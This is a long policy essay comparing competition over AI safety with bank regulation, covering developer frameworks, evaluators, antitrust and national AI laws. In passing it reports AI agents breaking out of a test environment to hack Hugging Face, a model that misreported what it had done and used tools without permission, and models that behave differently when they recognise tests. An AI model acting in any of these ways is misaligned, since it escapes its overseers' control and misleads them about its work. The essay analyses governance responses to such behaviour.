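OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clause that could lead to a race to the bottom. The company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework reserved a similar right.

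These conditions limit the clause less than they seem to. Once one dangerous system is available, a second adds less to the overall risk, so OpenAI could meet the condition about severe harm most easily when a rival had behaved worst. Suppose every developer has such a clause and safeguards rated 100 on some scale, and a newcomer releases a model with safeguards rated 40. Each of the others could lower its safeguards to 41 and still be more protective than the newcomer.

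Anthropic's current policy replaces the promise to pause with three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first applies if Anthropic is about to have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its own researchers or greatly speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. Anthropic would then delay the model until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second applies if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Anthropic would then match or exceed those safeguards, and delay its models until it could. The third applies if a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic would then make a "significant effort" to match it, but would not have to delay anything.

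The second commitment is the nearest thing in AI to a written rule for a race to the top, and banks and their regulators had no equivalent. Its weak point is the word "every". Suppose developers A and B have both made this commitment and would accept burdensome safeguards, but C would not. Neither A nor B has then promised to delay, because C's refusal means the condition fails for both. Each developer also needs good evidence about its rivals' safeguards, most of which are not public.

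Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, and it has plans that it expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do.

### What OpenAI and Moonshot held back in 2026

OpenAI was the developer that did stop training in 2026. In July, its agents broke out of their test environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the company found preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

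OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring systems used about 20% as much computing power as the training and evaluation they monitored. A rival that skipped the monitoring could do the same work without that extra computing power. By comparison, doubling the equity behind a bank loan in the earlier example raised the cost of funding it by only about 2.6%.

OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that a few days earlier Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. Anthropic may have been right about its measures, since the accident was OpenAI's. But the episode looks like a response to a shock at one company rather than two competitors raising a standard together.

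OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and cancelled the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the same month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview for *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) that the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue a task or use outside tools without permission. Zeff called the cancellation a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

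The decision shows that a developer can resist competitive pressure, since OpenAI gave up a model that was better than its existing ones at finishing long tasks. The sacrifice was limited, though. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier the same month, so customers already had a new model. OpenAI released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The standard Jain described was also relative. Requiring each model to be at least as safe as the last keeps safety from declining, but it doesn't establish that the last model was safe enough.

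The Chinese developer Moonshot also gave up some capability. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking than any earlier Moonshot model. Moonshot later published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, which lets other people run it and train it further. Once the weights are public, a developer can no longer add filters or monitor users, so what it leaves out of the training data matters more.

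Neither company seems to have acted because a rival's higher standard was winning customers. Their decisions support Barnard's weaker claim more than Anthropic's.

### Developers are more like banks than like regulators

Most of the encouraging evidence from banking concerns governments, which had taxpayers to protect. An AI developer has no taxpayers and profits directly from its products, so it is in the position of a bank. Banks spent much of the period after 2008 lobbying for weaker rules.

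The closest banking evidence on how AI developers might behave is Di Maggio and colleagues' study of American mortgage lenders. It found that lenders took more risk when nearby national banks gained the freedom to do so. If AI developers behave the same way, one company loosening its safeguards would lead others to loosen theirs wherever no law stops them.

Unlike a bank, a developer also writes its own framework, judges whether it has complied, and can change the terms. A bank that wanted a lower capital requirement had to persuade a regulator or the legislature. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

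The comparison is unfair to developers in one respect, because the largest have asked governments to regulate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government measures that would change developers' incentives and help them slow down together. Anthropic wants third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Some of this may be self-interest, because a leading company can comply with rules more easily than its smaller rivals, as the strongest banks can in Haufler and Maier's model. But a company that expects competition to erode its standards also has an honest reason to want a rule that binds everyone.

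### Who would pay more for safety

A bank's uninsured creditors have reason to reward safety with cheaper funding because they would lose money if the bank failed, but most victims of an AI disaster would have no connection to the company. Suppose a developer's shares are worth 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that its model causes damage of 50,000. The expected damage is 500, but the shareholders can lose at most 1,000, so their expected loss is only 10. A safeguard costing 100 that removed the danger would leave society 400 better off in expectation, but the shareholders 90 worse off. Investors will reward safety only to the extent that it protects their own money, which in this example is a fiftieth of the possible damage.

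Insurers could in principle charge riskier developers more, but they too cap what they will pay, and they give no discount for reducing a risk they refuse to cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had sought American regulators' permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

Customers are the most promising source of rewards for at least some kinds of safety. A company that lets an AI agent work on its files does not want the agent to lie about what it did or exceed its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra had these faults, so OpenAI may have had commercial as well as ethical reasons to cancel it. Customers have less reason to reward filters against biological weapons, because the filters protect people who have never used the product and customers notice them mainly when they block a harmless question.

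Better evidence may come from the stock market. Anthropic's shares have traded since November 2026, so researchers can study how investors react to news about its safety, as Morgan and colleagues did with bank stress tests. Both companies made their earlier decisions before there was a share price to study.

### Nothing like a capital ratio

Even willing investors and customers need some way to compare developers. A bank's CET1 ratio is an imperfect measure, but regulators define it, auditors check the accounts behind it, and anyone can compare one bank's 14% with another's 10%. AI developers, by contrast, mostly choose their own tests and thresholds.

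Anthropic's experience with biology shows how hard it is to measure a model's risk. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't prove that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

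The threshold for automated AI research has been just as awkward, and Anthropic revised it in both April and July 2026. It depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. AI might, for example, keep progress at its former rate when it would otherwise have slowed to half that. This doubles the pace compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic decided in July that it would not count, because the overall rate had not risen. Another developer could reasonably count it and report a different result for the same facts.

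Unlike loans, models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives this as one reason why examining a finished model is not enough (*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026). Another is that some of the worst failures can happen inside the company before release. The Hugging Face attack came from an internal test, and no check on the final product could have prevented it.

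Outsiders have tried to fill the gap with scorecards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. By that December, OpenAI had risen to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C. A race to the top would produce rising grades, and developers presumably dislike being ranked below a competitor. But the grades combine many judgements about published policies and reported practice, and a company can improve its grade partly by disclosing more. The index is therefore closer to a credit rating than to a capital ratio, although the developers do not pay to be graded.

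### Who chooses the evaluators

In the clearest case of one developer responding to another, OpenAI raised its standard for outside evaluation, at least on paper, because Anthropic had. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

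On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had offered. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but also thought their access fell well short of Altman's offer. Similarly, pressure from investors in 2010 led European governments to publish stress tests but not to make them demanding.

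Under Apollo Research's terms, six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

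Paid evaluators have some of the incentives that distorted credit ratings before 2008, when a bank could hire whichever agency offered the most favorable rating. On 29 September, OpenAI and five other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included independent audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six will hire their auditors by 31 December. If the companies choose the auditors themselves, a strict auditor risks losing the work to a more lenient one. Auditors would also have very few clients. One that earned its income equally from all six would lose a sixth of it if one company left, whereas a rating agency had many corporate bond issuers as clients.

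AI developers are less tempted to seek favourable audits than banks were to seek favourable ratings for mortgage securities, where a better rating directly let the bank sell more bonds at a high price. An AI audit has no such automatic effect yet, but it could if a law required a favourable audit before release.

Refusing payment would not remove the problem, because an evaluator still depends on the developer for access and may lose it after publishing something embarrassing. The relationship can also become closer than that of auditor and client. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's main audience in the pilot is OpenAI's researchers, so its work there resembles consulting more than auditing.

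Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by barring outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company and requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve them. The policy also advises against using teams whose success depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, but this still allows a team that gets most of its income from them. Having someone other than the developer assign the evaluator would be a stronger remedy, because developers could no longer shop around for evaluators, even if they still paid them.

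### Why developers cannot simply agree

If each developer would be careful as long as the others were, the obvious solution is an agreement. Bank regulators can make one because they are public authorities. The banks are not parties to the Basel agreement, and each government writes its rules into national law.

An AI developer may hold back a model on its own, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but agreeing with a competitor to do so could break American antitrust law. The law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If two developers agree to postpone their next models, customers wait longer for a better product and the companies are under less pressure to cut prices.

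On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought safety work need not wait for a waiver.

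Companies can make similar public statements without having agreed to anything, so the plaintiffs may well lose. But even a weak suit gives a company's lawyers a reason to discourage frank conversations with rivals. A public promise like Anthropic's, to delay if competitors have strong safeguards, is one of the few ways to coordinate without talking, but a plaintiff could try to present it as an invitation to collude.

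An antitrust exemption that let AI companies discuss how fast to release models could also let them use the same meetings to protect their profits or set standards that smaller rivals can't meet. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption for its paper *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss. Guidance would probably be enough to let companies share test methods or warn one another about an attack. An agreement to stop training is much harder to defend, because its purpose is to limit what the companies produce.

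The White House accord avoids part of the problem because each company made its commitments to the government. However, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as leaving self-regulation in place, and official encouragement does not by itself exempt companies from antitrust law. A government could avoid this difficulty by legally requiring every developer to wait, much as Basel III restricts dividends at every bank whose capital falls into the buffer.

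## Competition between governments over AI rules

A government that makes its own developers wait has to consider that developers abroad can carry on. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez made a similar claim about competition between governments over bank regulation. If the employees are right about countries, AI laws should have stalled or weakened wherever they threatened to drive business abroad. So far, governments have both weakened and strengthened their AI laws.

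### How the laws have moved

China acted early. Since August 2023, most companies offering a chatbot to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment. The final rules were milder than the draft and exempted AI that the public cannot use.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It also covers general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, and requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks.

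California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report certain incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York adopted a similar law that December. Its bill had banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, but the governor removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's. The change made compliance easier for developers and left both states near the laxer of the two standards. New York put its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator.

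The federal government has repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill, and that December President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a later House draft, which a safety group thought did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but in exchange would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Congress had passed neither by early December.

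Banking provides a warning about overriding state rules without replacing them. After the OCC overrode state predatory-lending laws in 2004, both national banks and some of their rivals took more risk. An AI law that freed every developer from state rules would lower standards directly, even if governments weren't competing to loosen their rules.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk part of its Act.

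| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Enforcement of rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Ban on apps that make fake nude images of people | none | 2 December 2026 |

The European Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and gave legal certainty as a reason for the new dates (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause.

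### Did competition cause the European delay?

In July 2025 a European Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, which the heads of dozens of large European companies were requesting. Mario Draghi, a former ECB president who had written an influential report on European competitiveness, also asked for a pause in September, and the Commission proposed the delay in November. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which was founded after the financial crisis as a counterweight to bank lobbying, told Euronews (2025) that this amounted to a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) also noted the language of competitiveness. But Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, complained that the amendment mainly bought time.

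Late technical standards were also a practical reason for delay. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems by October 2026. Without the others, companies had to work out for themselves what the Act required.

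In banking, the EU delayed the rules on trading, where customers can most easily move to a foreign bank. In AI, it delayed the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, which can hardly leave Europe, but kept to its schedule for developers of general-purpose models, which could in principle withdraw. Fear of relocation would have led it to do the opposite. Protecting European industry could explain the choice, because the high-risk rules apply to many European companies, while the strictest model rules fall mainly on American ones.

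American officials have pressed other governments to loosen their rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and objected to foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies. That November, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to softer EU digital rules. In 1987, by contrast, the United States used its market power to raise bank standards abroad.

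Britain also seems to have responded to Washington. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful AI models, but the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. In January 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority had postponed its bank rules until American plans were clearer.

### Does AI work move when rules differ?

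Nobody seems to have measured relocation in AI as well as Aiyar and colleagues measured it in British banking. The evidence is more scattered, and much of it concerns other kinds of law.

The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture-capital deals in EU technology firms became less common relative to deals in American firms after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. Some of that investment may have gone to the United States, and some may not have happened at all. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. News reports linked the move to American limits on investment in Chinese AI, so it shows that an AI company can relocate for legal reasons, but not that safety rules would cause a company to move.

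Users can move out of a regulator's reach much more easily than companies can. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered restrictions that kept ChatGPT offline in the country for about a month. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, and found that the Italians' output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time. OpenAI then added privacy notices and age checks to regain access, so the regulator got some of what it wanted even though some users could get around the block.

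Threats to leave are as hard to interpret as they were with Nordea. OpenAI warned in 2024 that California's stricter bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, but Newsom vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. SB 53 requires much less, and a developer that moved its headquarters but still did business in California would probably still have to comply.

Frontier developers also depend on specialised staff and very large data centres, which few places can offer. Governments' fear of falling behind other countries therefore probably matters more than their fear that developers will move abroad. It may also be harder to calm than a bank regulator's fear of losing business to foreign banks. A country that loses some lending can win it back later by changing its rules, but a government that sees AI as decisive for military power may think it can't recover a lost lead.

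### Where the harm falls

After 2008, governments had a reason to regulate banks strictly whatever their neighbours did, because their own taxpayers would pay for a failed bank. They have a similar reason to regulate AI strictly, but only for some harms. If hiring software rejects qualified applicants in France, the victims are in France and a French rule protects them. But a dangerous model can do damage anywhere, including in countries that had no say in how its developer trained it.

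How much a country can protect itself depends on how many of the leading AI developers it hosts. Suppose one country's developers account for 80% of the risk of a worldwide disaster and another's for 5%. If each country halved the risk from its own developers, the first would cut the total by 40% and the second by 2.5%. The United States, where most of the leading developers are, therefore has far more reason to act alone than Italy or Canada does. But it would also bear most of the commercial cost of doing so, while the rest of the world would share the benefit.

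Bank supervisors had disagreements, but they could all recognise a bank failure, whereas governments do not fully agree on what they want AI rules to prevent. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold the state's political values, while the EU wants to protect fundamental rights and the Trump administration has put American leadership first.

A narrower goal has more support. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither the call for a pact nor the hotline commits a government to hold back a model.

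### Setting terms for foreign developers

The EU has few leading AI developers but a large market, and its AI Act applies to any company that sells a model there. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator because of these rules.

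This leverage is limited by how much a developer would lose by leaving the market. Meta declined to release some of its models in the EU in 2024, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The rules also generally apply once a company puts a model on the market, so they are poorly suited to dangers that arise inside the company, as in the Hugging Face attack. The developer's home government is better placed to address these dangers. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

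Reciprocity works for the countercyclical buffer because each loan's borrower is in one country, and every lender can apply that country's rate. A developer can do much the same for harms that occur where the user is, for instance by blocking fake nude images for everyone in the EU. But if France requires filters that block help with cyberattacks and another country does not, an attacker in the second country can use the unfiltered version against a French hospital. Protection against such dangers depends on how safe the model is everywhere.

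An arrangement better suited to AI would have countries admit a foreign model only if its home government had checked it against an agreed standard. Countries could then rely on each other's inspections instead of repeating them. This would require governments to trust each other, and it would do little about models whose weights anyone can download.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the law

The break-in has had some political influence, but it is hard to separate from that of other events in 2026. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report published by ABC7 Los Angeles, presented the July letter as following the incident, although the employees' statement did not mention it. The debate in September had another trigger, the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*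 (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated".

By then Congress had dozens of AI bills, some meant to help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) nevertheless described the industry's warnings as meeting "political intransigence in Washington". The voluntary White House accord followed at the end of September. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws as of 2 December. The EU had begun enforcing its rules for AI models in August, but it had set that date two years earlier.

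This is weak evidence that a shock cannot move AI law, because less than five months had passed since the break-in. After Lehman Brothers failed, regulators took two years to settle the main numbers of Basel III, though American supervisors were stress-testing the largest banks within six months. The break-in was also a much smaller shock, without the large public losses that bank rescues threatened.

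A different AI scandal did lead to a ban. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale. An EU ban on tools that make such images became law that July, although the Commission had not included it in its proposal the previous November. Legislators may have agreed so quickly because the harm had identifiable victims and the ban cost most companies little.

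American law may change after the midterm elections of November 2026, which gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Stanton (2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*) that voters had shown they were unhappy about AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation, which Congress could override only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) thought a federal standard possible but did not expect the patchwork of state laws to disappear. They reported that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the elections. If investors were reacting to the prospect of regulation, they saw it as a cost, but a race to the top would require them to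 reward it.

### Proposals to pace development

The employees' letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of pacing automated AI research, so that governments would have the option. Contrary to headlines, it did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

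Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) still defends the race to the top and describes how competition for staff can drive it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This would be a true race to the top, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and his company benefits from the story. He also accepts that such a race isn't enough, because a single company that refuses to take part could put the public at risk.

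The legislation Amodei proposes has five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, or training and use inside the company, through a defined legal process.
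- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The waiting period would set a developer back by less than its full length, because researchers could go on using the older model. If the new model would double the speed of research, researchers using the old one would do in 90 days what they could have done in 45, so the developer would lose 45 days. If the new model would make research ten times faster, the loss would be 81 days. The rule would therefore slow developers most when AI is speeding up its own development the most, which is when Amodei wants it to.

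Anthropic already waits 14 days and has postponed training its next model from November to January. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a related proposal, on the same day as Amodei's essay, for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. He would restrict China's access to chips and data centres and protect American models from theft, so that China could not use an American slowdown to catch up. Strict rules would then put the United States at less of a disadvantage, but these measures may also make an agreement harder to reach. Oatley and Nabors thought the first Basel accord was partly a way to take income from Japanese banks, and Chinese officials could easily see a common AI standard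 in a similar way, as an attempt to keep China behind.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that industry leaders would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that large developers can absorb fixed costs but the many small companies that adapt models for particular customers cannot. A $20 million compliance bill would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion and all the revenue of one earning $20 million.

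A size threshold addresses much of this. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models, and Amodei's proposals concern frontier models. But a threshold can leave out something dangerous, as American bank rules left out Silicon Valley Bank. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and modify.

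The self-interest Sacks describes is plausible, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad. Some of the proposals would also hurt Anthropic, because a government could block its models and the waiting period would most slow whichever company has the best model. Regulatory capture is more likely to show up in the details, especially in who sets the thresholds and who licenses the testers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but does not want the industry to police itself, least of all led by the company that is winning.

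### If the first large failure cannot be repaired

A government that tightens its rules after a bank failure suffers one crisis but may avoid the next. Tightening rules afterward does not help if the first AI failure is irreversible. Governments would then have to act on forecasts and near misses, which legislatures are slow to do. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) warns that in the years Congress can take to act, AI may go from a toy to something far more capable than any existing system.

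Regulators can learn from near misses only if somebody reports them. Banking regulators would learn little if banks had to report only the losses that had already made them fail. As signed in 2025, SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but a model's escape that harms nobody might fall outside both clauses.

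Governments could also decide in advance how to respond to a warning sign, as Basel III does with its conservation buffer. An AI law could require a developer to stop training for a fixed period if a model broke out of a test environment, or if licensed testers found that it had a specified ability. But AI tests are much less reliable than banks' financial accounts, so the rule would sometimes stop harmless work. An expiry date would force legislators to review the rule, but it would also give the industry a regular opportunity to weaken it.

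### Different national rules or a common minimum

Romano objected to common bank rules because one mistake affects everyone. This objection is stronger for AI because nobody yet knows which tests work. Suppose a test misses 30% of dangerous models. If two governments both use it, 30% still get through, but if they use independent tests that each miss 30% and a developer must pass both, only 9% do. Requiring both tests causes more false alarms, however. If each wrongly fails 10% of safe models, the two together fail 19%. Different rules also let governments learn from one another and let each decide how to treat harms that stay within its borders, such as unfair hiring.

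But a variety of tests protects people only if a model has to pass all of them before it can harm anyone, and a dangerous model may be able to cause harm from the most lenient country. The case for a common minimum is therefore strongest for catastrophic misuse and loss of control, including during training and internal use. Like Basel's minimum, a common minimum for AI could leave countries free to be stricter. A federal law that overrides state rules would instead set a maximum within the United States, which makes sense only if its standard is high enough.

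A minimum standard of this kind might need few countries at first, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. In 1987 a deal between the United States and Britain was enough to bring in the rest. But those two were close allies whose banks wanted the same rules, while the American and Chinese governments each see the other's progress as a threat. The American-Chinese hotline could at least give both governments shared evidence of accidents. Bank supervisors had plenty of such evidence about banks when they wrote Basel III.
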